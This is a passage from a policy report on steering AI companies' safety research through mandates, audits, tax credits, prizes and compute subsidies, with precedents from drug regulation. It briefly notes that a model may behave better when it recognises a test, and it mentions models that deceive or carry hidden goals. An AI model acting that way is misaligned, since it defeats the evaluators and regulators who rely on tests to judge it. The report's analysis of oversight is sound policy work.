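| Genuine safety research | 200 | 500 | +300 |
| Relabelled product testing | 0 | 500 | +500 |
| Reported safety research | 200 | 1,000 | +800 |

The company reports an increase of $800 million, but only $300 million of it, or 37.5 per cent, is additional. If the government had asked for 7 per cent, the company could have met the target just by relabelling existing research.

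A steer without a penalty can do even worse. Suppose the company gets goodwill worth 10 cents for each dollar of safety research it reports. Relabelling product testing as safety research costs 2 cents per dollar, while diverting money to safety research costs 30 cents per dollar, so the company relabels all of its product testing and diverts nothing. Its reported spending on safety research rises from $200 million to $700 million, but the research itself doesn't change.

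A fine for false labels would help more than a fine for missing the target. If the company has a 25 per cent chance of being caught and the fine is $2 for each relabelled dollar, relabelling a dollar costs 50 cents on average. Diverting real money is then cheaper, and the true gain rises to $800 million. But to collect the fine, the regulator would have to prove that the product testing was not safety research, which would require a clear definition of safety research.

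Research can be relabelled as safety research without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues list public relations and researchers' efforts to please funders as causes of safetywashing. They also describe a more innocent cause, which is that people assume anything from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher must be safety research. An accountant who counts a safety team's whole budget as safety research may sincerely believe the total is right.

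### The company knows more than the government

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power frontier AI companies use, but these estimates don't show how a company divides its research between safety and everything else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the group estimates the computing power that each of five frontier developers uses for research and for running models. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that frontier companies have stopped publishing the number of parameters in their models, a basic measure of size, but that outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training.

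Anthropic's public prospectus from October 2026 lets outsiders make only a rough estimate of its spending on safety research. The company reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If all of that had paid for research, and the sample week in July was typical, the 6 per cent for safety would come to about $540 million. The true amount was probably lower, since some of the computing served customers, but the accounts don't show by how much.

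Anthropic may not know the exact figure either. Gan quotes the company as saying it plans and assesses computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A government that demanded the figure now would probably get another estimate, so it would first have to require companies to record their computing by workload.

Outside reviewers can reduce the gap if the company gives them access. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, including the results of an internal survey. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. This was a small mistake, but METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A ministry that read only the company's summary could easily have missed both problems.

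### Nobody can order a discovery

A government can order a company to hire fifty interpretability researchers, but it can't order them to find out why a model deceives people. A failed project is also weak evidence that the company didn't try. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious research programme has a 20 per cent chance of success and a token one has a 5 per cent chance. If a regulator starts out thinking a company's programme is equally likely to be serious or token, learning that it failed lowers the chance that it was serious only from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent, which is far too small a change to justify a fine.

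The company may not know what its research will achieve either. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. This uncertainty is normal at the frontier, where companies have to pay for many experiments to learn which ideas work, as Epoch AI explains in its comparison of research and training costs.

Governments could respond by requiring effort and accepting whatever results follow. A model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers some support for this. In it, a regulator has to fix how a company divides its computing between capability research, safety research and serving customers before anyone knows how productive the safety research will be. In the ten versions he tried where safety research doesn't speed up capabilities, the regulator's split never raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.28 percentage points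 compared with the best split for a regulator who knew how productive it would be.

So a regulator might not need to predict which research will succeed before setting a sensible share. But Gan took his main risk figures from another group's worked example. He also assumes the regulator can see how the company uses its computing and enforce the split, whereas a real regulator would first have to solve the measurement problems above.

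### Competitors benefit, and research can move

Safety research often helps companies that didn't pay for it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would save its developer $60 million in accidents and lost customers. If four rivals could copy the result and save $60 million each, the project would be worth $300 million to the industry, but the developer would still lose $40 million by funding it alone. Arbel calls this the "appropriability problem" and adds that a company that finds a commercially valuable safety technique has a reason to keep it secret.

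Competition also affects who is available to do safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a fierce race gives companies and governments reasons to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities. Such a race also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next arrives.

This problem is smaller for research that gives a company little competitive edge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by scientists from several countries, points out that some safety advances are of this kind and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. A method for stopping AI agents from damaging each other's systems might be one such advance, but a method for making a model more reliable at office work probably wouldn't be.

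A steer to one company does little about competition, because that company gives up time or money while its rivals carry on. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing as a refusal to slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators in. About a month later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay on its own, so competition evidently leaves companies some room to slow down. But six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently committing 10 per cent of the research budget. A rule that covered every large developer would spread the burden more evenly, although rivals abroad might escape it.

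A steer is also hard to enforce across borders. If one country demanded a minimum amount of safety research on its territory, a company could transfer existing researchers to its local subsidiary on paper, without adding any research worldwide. If the country demanded a share of worldwide research instead, its inspectors would need records from offices where they have no legal powers. A company that objected strongly enough could move some of the work abroad, though data centres take years to build and many researchers won't want to move their families.

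Governments have more power over what companies sell in their markets. Arbel notes that American incentives for energy-efficient products led Asian manufacturers to redesign their appliances, cars and solar panels. He wants a similar tax credit for customers who buy certified AI services. This could work well for safeguards that inspectors can test, just as they can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses. But nobody can examine a finished AI model and calculate how much safety research its developer paid for.

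### Which problems also affect risk-mitigation duties?

The European Commission will face several of these problems when it enforces Article 55. The companies know more about their models than Commission officials do, many of their staff and records are outside Europe, and "adequate" is about as vague as "safety research". Poor benchmarks also make mitigation harder to judge. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people may judge less safe than the older GPT-2 because only GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon. A regulator therefore has to consider a model's score and also who can use it and for what.

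The Commission at least has a product to examine. Its testers can try to break a safeguard themselves and may have an answer within days. They don't need to know where the company built the safeguard or how much it spent. The answer can still be wrong, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which Anthropic's draft prospectus calls a "significant limitation". Even so, testing a safeguard is much faster than finding out whether a research idea was any good, which can take ten years.

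Additionality, or whether a company does more than it would have done anyway, is mainly a problem for research. A government that steers research needs to know what the company would have done without the request, which nobody can observe. A law requiring a filter does little harm if the company would have installed one anyway for commercial reasons, and the public is protected either way.

AI companies are growing too fast for last year's safety spending to be a good baseline for judging whether a company has responded to a government's request. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety's share had stayed the same, its computing budget would have almost quadrupled without any change in the company's priorities. Safety's share of the total is a better guide, though it can also change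 for reasons unrelated to the request.

### How to make research effort easier to check

Governments could begin with a narrower definition. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation to capability, and that companies claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved more than general progress would explain. One way to test this is to compare the same model with and without a new technique. Voluntary versions of this rule haven't lasted. Early robustness researchers proposed measures that accounted for capability, but later researchers gradually returned to measures that didn't.

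It would also help to have a reporting form on which companies list research into new methods separately from product testing, the monitoring of models in use, and tests that the law already requires. In the invented case above, the $500 million would appear as product testing, and ministers could see that research had grown by $300 million. Companies would still argue about which line a project belongs on, but an auditor could examine those arguments one at a time.

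Auditors could also check the totals if companies kept written rules for dividing shared costs and applied the same rules every year. The outside auditors promised in the White House Accord would still need a target to check against, because the accord sets no amount of computing for safety research, as Gan points out.

Computing logs could provide much better evidence than a labelled sample week. Researchers would give every job a project code before running it, and auditors would inspect the programs and results of randomly chosen jobs. If a fifth of the supposed safety jobs were something else, a random sample of 20 of them would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one false label. An auditor who recognised only half of the false labels would still have about an 88 per cent chance of finding one. Cloud providers can confirm some of the record because, as Gan notes, they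 can see whether a customer is training a model or running one.

The auditor should also ask whether the safety work helps the company build more powerful models. In Gan's main case, a regulator who doesn't know this may accept up to 5.9 percentage points more risk of catastrophe than a fully informed one. Learning the answer removes that gap, while learning whether safety research is unproductive leaves it unchanged. The exact numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but a regulator clearly needs to know whether safety work also advances capabilities.

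Publication would let other scientists do some of the checking, by judging whether a paper is about safety and whether the work is any good. Rivals could also use the results. Companies have good reasons to keep some findings private, such as a new way to get around every developer's safeguards, but they could show those to a government institute first. Papers don't measure effort, but if a company reported $1 billion of safety research and published three short papers, an auditor would know to ask for the computing logs.

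## Can subsidies, contracts and computing access change what companies research?

A government that cannot or will not fine companies for ignoring a steer can reward those that follow it. It can cut their taxes, buy their products, offer a prize, lend them computing power or give them an award. These rewards can increase safety research, but the size of the increase depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as how a tax credit treats last year's spending. No country seems to have tried a tax credit for AI safety research, so the best evidence comes from ordinary research tax credits and from medicine.

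| Reward | Who checks | What they check | What the state can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for research | Tax authority, with technical advisers | Spending records and publications | The credit, and past credits if the law allows |
| Tax credit for buyers | A certifier | The finished system | The certificate, and with it the customers' discount |
| Preference in public contracts | Contracting officers | Whatever evidence the contract demands | The preference or the contract |
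| Prize or purchase guarantee | Judges, or a product regulator | The result | The payment |
| Public computing power | The operator of the computers | What users run | Access |
| Official award | Examiners | The company's practices or results | The title |

### A tax credit for safety research

The most specific proposal is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo written for Congress in 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The memo proposes a tax credit for developers worth 25 per cent of their spending on "AI security research and responsible development". To qualify, a developer would have to increase this spending from the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security), and keep a public policy on how it handles risk as its models improve. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme, which would expire after ten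 years.

The policy requirement adds little now that California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The publication requirement is more useful, because rivals could use the findings and other scientists could judge them. A company with a commercially valuable method might still keep it secret and give up the 25 per cent.

The memo's list of qualifying research is very broad. It includes alignment and protection against attacks, but also data privacy, oversight frameworks and "human-AI collaboration". A team that improves a chatbot's interface could probably claim that its work fits that last category. The IRS would have to decide whether to accept the claim, and could consult NIST and the Federal Trade Commission when it wrote the definitions.

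Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, want to combine a research credit with tax breaks for buyers of secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of their article, writes that the proposal would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as alignment research and testing against attacks, and refine them later. He adds that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge such claims and might need outside help.

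Taking back past credits could be a much bigger threat than the state fines. A company that had claimed $50 million a year for four years could lose $200 million after a serious accident, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million for a violation in California. But a company that had never claimed the credit would lose nothing, however little safety research it did. The threat would also give claimants another reason to hide an accident.

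Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Republicans in March 2025 to put its credit in that year's budget bill, as Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported. The final law instead restored the immediate deduction for the cost of research done in the United States, according to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The deduction helps a company's capability research as much as its safety research.

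Congress does consider narrower credits. A bill summarised by congress.wiki (2025) would give small businesses a credit for 10 per cent of the cost of research on fentanyl and certain other dangerous drugs. Congressional auditors would report after five years on what the credit had supported. The AI credit that two House members proposed in February 2026 was for training workers. It would cover 30 per cent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*.

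### Two readings of the 25 per cent

The memo leaves open whether a company that beats last year's spending gets 25 per cent of everything it spends or only of the increase. For a company that spent $200 million last year, the difference is enormous:

| Spending this year | Credit if all spending counts | Credit if only the increase counts |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0 | 0 |
| $201 million | $50.25 million | $0.25 million |
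| $300 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| $400 million | $100 million | $50 million |

If all spending counts, the company receives $50.25 million for reporting another $1 million of safety research, which it could probably do by relabelling a single project. It could then add another $1 million each year and collect about $50 million each time, while its safety research grew by half a per cent a year.

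If only the increase counts, the credit is much weaker than it looks. An extra dollar earns 25 cents this year but also raises next year's base by a dollar, which takes 25 cents off next year's credit as long as the company still qualifies. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, 25 cents next year is worth 22.7 cents today:

25 − 25 ÷ 1.1 = 2.3 cents

A company could do better by bunching its spending. If it alternated between $150 million one year and $250 million the next, it would still average $200 million a year and would collect $25 million every second year. That would be a bad way to run a research team, but a finance department might find ways to change when the bills are paid without changing when the research is done.

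In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of the proposal, Haykel seems to apply the credit to all qualifying spending. His hypothetical developer makes $40 million in qualifying investments and gets a $10 million credit. But he also writes that the rule about last year's spending stops the credit from subsidising existing work, which would be true only if the credit applied just to the increase in spending.

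He also confuses matters by calling the $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. A $10 million credit cuts the tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income from the 21 per cent federal corporate tax cuts it by only $2.1 million. Treated as an exemption, the 25 per cent credit would be worth about 5 per cent.

Congress has already faced the problem of a moving base. Its first research credit, in 1981, paid 25 per cent of spending above the average of the previous three years, and in 1989 legislators replaced that base with one that didn't rise with a company's recent research. Companies can now choose between a credit of 20 per cent of spending above a base amount and a simplified credit of 14 per cent, as Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* explains. The simplified credit's base is half the average of the previous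 three years. If a safety research credit used that base and a 25 per cent rate, a company would gain about 14.6 cents for each extra dollar of safety research, after accounting for the reduction in its later credits. That is more than six times as much as under the second reading of the memo.

### What research credits have achieved

Economists have studied ordinary research tax credits for decades, and most think they increase research. Hall and Van Reenen (2000), in *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, concluded from the studies then available that a dollar of tax credit led to about a dollar of additional research. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002), in *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, compared nine rich countries and found that a 10 per cent fall in the cost of research increased the amount of research by just over 1 per cent in the short run and nearly 10 per cent in the long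 run.

Suppose the long-run figure held for AI safety, and a company already planned to double its safety spending from $200 million to $400 million. If all spending counted, research would be 25 per cent cheaper and the company would do about $100 million more. The government would pay $125 million, or $1.25 for each additional dollar of research. If only the increase counted, the effective discount would be 2.3 per cent and the company would add only $9 million. The government would still pay $52 million, or nearly $6 for each additional dollar, because most of the money would go to growth that was already planned. In an industry growing this fast, counting only the increase could therefore cost the government less in total but more for each additional dollar of research.

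More spending does not always mean more research. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that much of the increase in US government research spending went into higher pay for scientists. AI safety researchers are even scarcer, so companies might use part of a credit to outbid one another for the same people.

A Chinese tax break, InnoCom, provides the best measurement of relabelling. Under rules in place since 2008, it cuts a large company's income tax rate from 25 to 15 per cent if the company reports research spending of at least 3 per cent of its sales. A company with sales of 1 billion yuan and taxable profits of 100 million therefore saves 10 million yuan in tax when its reported research spending reaches 30 million.

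Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined manufacturers' tax returns and found a large cluster of companies just above the research-spending thresholds for the tax cut. These companies reported unusually low administrative expenses other than research. Chinese accounting rules classify research as an administrative expense, so a company can relabel ordinary office costs as research. Inventing costs is harder because the tax authority keeps the invoices from companies' suppliers.

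The tax break raised reported research by 25 per cent at large companies, 17 per cent at medium-sized ones and 10 per cent at small ones in 2011. Using a model of companies' choices, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2 per cent of reported research was relabelled. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, one of the four economists, said that the policy had still increased real research and that relabelling made the policy "more costly than you otherwise would think" (Tong, 2018, *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds*).

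Relabelling could be a bigger problem for an AI safety credit than it was for the Chinese programme. An auditor can usually tell office rent from laboratory work, but may find it harder to tell safety research from ordinary product testing, because both may involve the same people running the same model.

The economists also found that an ordinary credit did better than the threshold where relabelling was hard, but that the threshold could do better where relabelling was easy, since officials had fewer claims to audit and could examine each more closely. This advantage would matter less for frontier AI, because the IRS could audit every large developer under either system. A more useful feature of the Chinese threshold is that it depends on sales, so a company that does more research this year doesn't face a higher threshold next year.

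### The Orphan Drug Act

Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards American drug companies for developing treatments for rare diseases, generally those with fewer than 200,000 patients in the country. Its tax credit originally covered half the cost of clinical trials, but Congress cut that to a quarter starting in 2018. Hundreds of these drugs have reached patients since the act passed. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed what they spent it on.

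The act's success isn't due to the tax credit alone. The act also gives the maker of an approved orphan drug seven years in which the regulator won't approve the same drug from a competitor for that disease. For an expensive medicine, those seven years can be worth far more than the credit, which covers a quarter of the trial costs. The AI proposals offer no comparable protection.

Wesley Yin's *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008) found a lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a one-off increase for the rarest. Companies responded most where they could also expect customers. A credit for safety research would probably likewise favour work on making office agents more reliable over work on problems that no customer has noticed yet.

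Critics also object that the act rewards companies for drugs that didn't need its incentives. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that of roughly 450 drugs with orphan approval, more than 70 were first sold for common conditions. One was Humira, an arthritis treatment that was then the world's best-selling medicine.

Legislators could copy the drug scheme's division of work, in which the Food and Drug Administration decides which drugs qualify as orphans and the IRS only has to check the expenses. For AI, a technical body such as CAISI could approve research projects before companies claimed for them. Approval would be harder than for drugs, though, because officials can count patients with a disease but have no agreed way to measure how much a project improves safety.

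### Would a credit matter to a rich company?

These sums are tiny compared with OpenAI's spending commitments. *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* (Warren, 2026) cites reports that the company had committed to spend more than $1 trillion. A credit of $50.25 million is about 0.005 per cent of that. Companies also seek much larger subsidies for building AI. In late 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). The credit would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre.

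Arbel replies that the total budget is the wrong comparison. A research director with a spare team of engineers or cluster of chips has to decide where to assign it, and a credit could change that decision even at an enormous company. He is right that the next dollar spent matters more than the total budget, but the credit still has to be large enough to change the decision.

The invented company in the relabelling example lost 30 cents of profit for each dollar it diverted to safety research and gained 10 cents of goodwill. A credit worth 25 cents would raise the reward to 35 cents, enough for the company to divert the money, but a credit worth 2.3 cents would raise it to only 12.3 cents. With the smaller credit, the company would keep its research unchanged and still relabel its product testing, because relabelling cost only 2 cents per dollar.

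The relative cost of safety and capability research also depends on what other subsidies cover. Capability research can already qualify for the general research tax credit. In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to relax a rule that can disqualify spending on rented computing when the company claiming the credit is the computer's "primary user". Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), an opinion column, supports the request because AI companies often reserve capacity in data centres that others own and run. Relaxing the rule would make capability and safety experiments cheaper by the same percentage, so only an extra credit for safety would make a director more likely to choose the safety experiment.

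A company must also owe tax before it can use an ordinary tax credit. OpenAI had not yet made a profit when Warren wrote her letter. Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive the credit as cash or sell it to another company. Paying cash would make the credit similar to a grant, except that the IRS would pay every company that met the conditions and could not choose the best projects.

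### Buyers and public contracts

Arbel's tax credit for buyers of certified AI services avoids the problem of measuring research. He suggests a rate of perhaps 10 per cent, which would save a business $100,000 in tax if it spent $1 million a year on a certified service. A developer that lost its certificate would become more expensive than its certified rivals. The certifier would test for things that customers may not pay enough for, such as resistance to attacks and safeguards against misuse by the system itself.

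Someone would have to write the standards and run the tests, and CAISI is one candidate. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Arbel concedes that nobody has a full set of criteria yet and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

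Certification would encourage research only if the tests were slightly beyond what companies could already pass. If every leading model passed on the first day, the government would be subsidizing purchases that customers were making anyway. A 10 per cent credit on $50 billion of certified sales a year would cost $5 billion annually. Developers could also keep part of that money by raising their prices. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists incidence, the question of who really gains or pays, among the difficulties of AI tax policy, along with measurement and the movement of activity elsewhere.

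Public contracts give a government similar power without a new tax law. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that show leadership in safety. They would get priority in federal purchasing, quicker security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. He cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to a leading AI company. The dispute is also a warning that a department can use its purchasing power for priorities other than safety.

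An agency could ask bidders to disclose their spending on safety research or to show how they tested a model for deception. A contracting officer can check whether the documents arrived, but needs expert help to judge them. The Pentagon lets some suppliers charge part of their independent research to their contracts, and its auditors examine the costs. AI companies would probably resist similar audits, since businesses that sell ordinary commercial products to the government at fixed prices usually don't face them.

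### Paying for results

With a prize, officials pay if somebody solves the problem, so they don't have to know how much a company spent or what it called the work. For AI safety, the problem might be to find hidden goals that examiners had trained into models the contestants had never seen, with few false alarms.

A company competing for a prize pays its own costs, so it will consider the chance of failure. If a project costs $100 million and has a 20 per cent chance of winning, the prize has to be at least $500 million for the company to break even on average. A small laboratory might not be able to finance the attempt, however large the prize. Prizes also work only for problems that officials can describe in advance, which excludes research meant to discover what the problem is.

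Purchase guarantees work in much the same way. Arbel points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, provided that the Food and Drug Administration authorised the vaccine. The companies knew what they had to deliver and which agency would judge it. AI safety has no standard product to buy and no regulator to approve one, so officials would have to write the test before they could offer the guarantee.

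Arbel also suggests using patents to reward companies for sharing safety methods. A developer that patented a method would have to license it to everyone on fair terms for a modest royalty, which would let it recover some of its costs. But the royalty would bring in money only if rivals wanted the method, so patents too favour research with commercial uses.

### Medals and flags

Official recognition costs the government very little. The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987, comes with no cash prize, yet a study for the agency that runs it estimated benefits of about $820 for every dollar of cost. American workplaces that join the Labor Department's Voluntary Protection Programs get a flag, and report injury rates about half the average for their industries. Arbel wants a presidential medal for AI safety research, awarded to perhaps three organisations a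 year. Each would have to publish some of its methods or tools.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Workplaces with good safety records are the most likely to apply for a flag, so their low injury rates may have little to do with the programme. In 2009, congressional auditors found that some workplaces had stayed in the programme after serious safety failings contributed to fatal accidents there. Winners have no reason to keep improving if officials hardly ever withdraw the award.

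Arbel also proposes a public leaderboard and argues that companies can't reliably reach the top by gaming it. That is too optimistic, because scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow general ability. A medal for a specific discovery would be harder to game, because the judges could read the paper and ask other scientists to repeat the work. A medal might also help frontier companies recruit good researchers, who are among the few resources they struggle to get.

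### Cheaper computing power

Governments can also offer computing time on public machines. The operator can see what users run and cut off anyone who uses the machines for something else, so checking is easier than with a tax credit. But a frontier company that moves a safety project to a public computer frees its own chips for capability research. The operator would see a genuine safety project, though the company's total effort on safety might not have changed.

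Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when computing gets cheaper for companies that are racing to build a dangerous technology. In their model, each company divides its computing between performance (*x*) and safety (*y*):

*p* = *B* × *x*^β

*s* = *A* × *y*^α ÷ *p*^θ

Here *p* is performance and *s* is safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the company is at each, while α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves them. The parameter θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and its chance of not causing a disaster is *s* ÷ (1 + *s*). If a disaster happens, the winner gets no prize and every company suffers a loss.

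When the companies are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α ÷ β and more likely if θ is above it. The reason is that doubling both *x* and *y* multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). Take two companies with α and β both equal to 0.5, and start each at *s* = 4, which is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that both avoid it is 64 per cent. If both then double their computing for each purpose, the result depends on θ:

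| θ | Each company's safety, *s* | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.76 | 68 per cent |
| 1.5 | 3.36 | 59 per cent |

Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI, and it may differ between a chatbot and an agent that can run a laboratory. A government that made computing cheaper for everyone would therefore be taking a risk, because the result depends on θ.

A discount for only one company is even harder to get right. A small discount can make matters worse by intensifying the race. A huge one makes disaster very unlikely in the model, because the favoured company gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. That result assumes the company wants performance only to win the race. A real company would also want a better product to sell, and few governments would want to give one business such a lead.

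Favouring the more careful company doesn't always help either. If one company thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the worried one. If their views differ only a little, the subsidy can do harm. If the careful company is careful because a disaster would hurt it more, it is often better to subsidise its reckless rival, because a lead gives the reckless company less reason to skimp on safety, and the careful one won't skimp much anyway. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove that they always hold.

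A government could also attach a condition to the discount. Jensen and colleagues suggest, as a topic for future research, contracts in which a company commits to a certain level of safety in return for cheaper computing. Such a contract could also address the freed chips if it covered the whole company. To keep its discount, a developer would have to show that its total computing for safety had risen, including work on its own machines.

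## What happened in other industries when safety research became compulsory?

American drug companies, American carmakers and British gambling operators had more say over how much safety work to do or fund until new laws required it of them. The laws mostly led to more research or more funding for it, but some of it came very late. Drug companies finished only about a quarter of the required studies in children by the original deadline, and carmakers had until the early 1980s to meet limits that Congress had set for 1975 and 1976. Compulsion seems to have worked best where officials could check compliance without judging the research, and could stop companies that didn't comply from selling.

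### Medicines after approval

The trials that win approval for a new medicine often involve too few people to reveal rare side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore wants companies to keep studying their drugs once they are on sale. It used to rely mostly on companies agreeing to do this. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* (Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 90 per cent of these studies between 1990 and 2004 were ones that companies had agreed to do. A statute that took effect in March 2008 gave the FDA power to order studies of serious safety risks.

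Most of the studies are now compulsory. Since fiscal 2018, the agency has imposed an average of 299 "postmarketing requirements" a year and obtained 84 "postmarketing commitments", according to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. A requirement is a study that a statute or regulation obliges the company to do. A commitment is one that the company promises in writing, although no law obliges it to. This is how the studies that date from fiscal 2018 stood on 30 September 2024:

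| Status | 316 requirements | 100 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Report submitted, FDA yet to decide | 6 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Released, because the FDA dropped the study | 20 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Unfinished but on schedule | 15 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Delayed | 24 per cent | 10 per cent |

Companies fulfilled their promises to do studies about twice as often as their legal duties. This gap doesn't by itself show that compulsion was a mistake, because the two groups contain different studies. A company can decline to promise a study that it doubts it can finish. The FDA imposes requirements for serious risks, for medicines that children might take, and for drugs approved early whose benefits still need confirming.

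In September 2024, 30 per cent of open requirements were off schedule, compared with 20 per cent of open commitments. The children's studies account for most of that difference. Without them, 23 per cent of open requirements (237 of 1,016) were off schedule.

The relative ease of commitments also seems to explain little of the gap. Wallach and colleagues examined 331 commitments for drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 and put 82 per cent of them in a catch-all category that includes manufacturing and quality checks, but the FDA leaves manufacturing commitments out of its yearly figures. Among the 89 commitments whose progress the FDA had to make public, 27 (30 per cent) were for new clinical trials, compared with 110 of the 437 requirements (25 per cent) for drugs approved in the same years. For another 15 of the 89, a company only had to finish a trial already under way or hand over its results,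 which must have made the commitments a little easier overall.

A drug company probably also has more reason to keep a promise to the FDA than an AI company has to keep one made at a summit. The drug company has to report its progress every year and will need the FDA's approval for its next drug, while an AI company doesn't need the White House's approval to release its next model.

Companies do plenty of research that no regulator asked for, but much of it doesn't address the questions a regulator would ask. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* covers 37 medicines that the FDA approved without asking for further clinical studies. Companies ran trials on 31 of them, but only 12 per cent of the 600 trials dealt solely with the use that the FDA originally approved. Most often, the companies were testing new or expanded uses, which could bring in more customers, while another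 safety study of the existing use might only drive some away. This is better evidence for compulsion than the completion rates, because it shows which questions companies tend to neglect when they choose for themselves.

The duty is fairly easy to check because each study has set dates for its protocol, completion and final report. The FDA can see that a company has missed a date before anyone judges the science. If the study concerns a serious safety risk, missing a date breaks the law unless the company shows good cause, and the FDA can seek a fine.

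Even so, companies did not submit 101 of the 750 progress reports due in fiscal 2024. The schedule is also a poor measure of quality. For 32 of the 33 new trials that companies had promised, Wallach and colleagues could not tell from the FDA's approval letters how many patients the company was supposed to enrol.

### Medicines for children

Doctors often give children drugs that companies have tested only in adults. To change this, Congress has tried both rewarding companies for testing drugs in children and requiring them to do so. Since 1997, the FDA has been able to request studies in children, which a company can decline or carry out in return for six more months without generic competition. In 1998 the FDA issued a rule requiring such studies for certain new drugs. A federal court struck down the rule in 2002 because the agency had no authority to make it, according to the Congressional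 Research Service's *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*. Congress gave the FDA that authority in 2003 through the Pediatric Research Equity Act, which exempts uses that qualify for the Orphan Drug Act's rewards.

The mandatory route has produced more changes to drug labels, which tell doctors how to use a medicine. The FDA approved 425 changes concerning children between July 1998 and October 2011. According to the National Academies, the agency attributed 54 per cent of them to required studies, 35 per cent to rewarded ones and 11 per cent to both. One product can have several changes (FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes*), and 39 of the 425 didn't rest on new studies in children.

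The two laws led to label changes at closer rates in the early years. *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* attributes more than 300 studies and 148 label changes to the reward from 1998 to May 2008, or about 15 changes a year. The Congressional Research Service (2007) counted 63 changes from the mandatory law between 2003 and 2006, or about 20 a year if nearly all came after the act passed in December 2003.

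The reward is expensive, at least for successful drugs. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, estimated the costs and revenues for four of the 254 drugs that earned the extra six months between 2002 and 2023:

| Drug | Trials | Estimated revenue from the extra six months | Approved for children as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 2 | $65 million | No |
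| Dasatinib | 5 | $389 million | Yes |
| Eribulin | 3 | $42 million | No |
| Ruxolitinib | 2 | $741 million | No |

The twelve trials cost the manufacturers $156 million, including the cost of capital, and the extra months were worth $1.24 billion, or nearly $8 for each dollar invested. Patients and insurers bore less than the $1.24 billion, because they would have paid something for generic copies. The four drugs are also a small and probably unusual sample. But the table shows a basic weakness of the design. The reward depends on how well a drug sells rather than how useful the research is, so ruxolitinib's two trials earned almost 18 times as much as eribulin's three.

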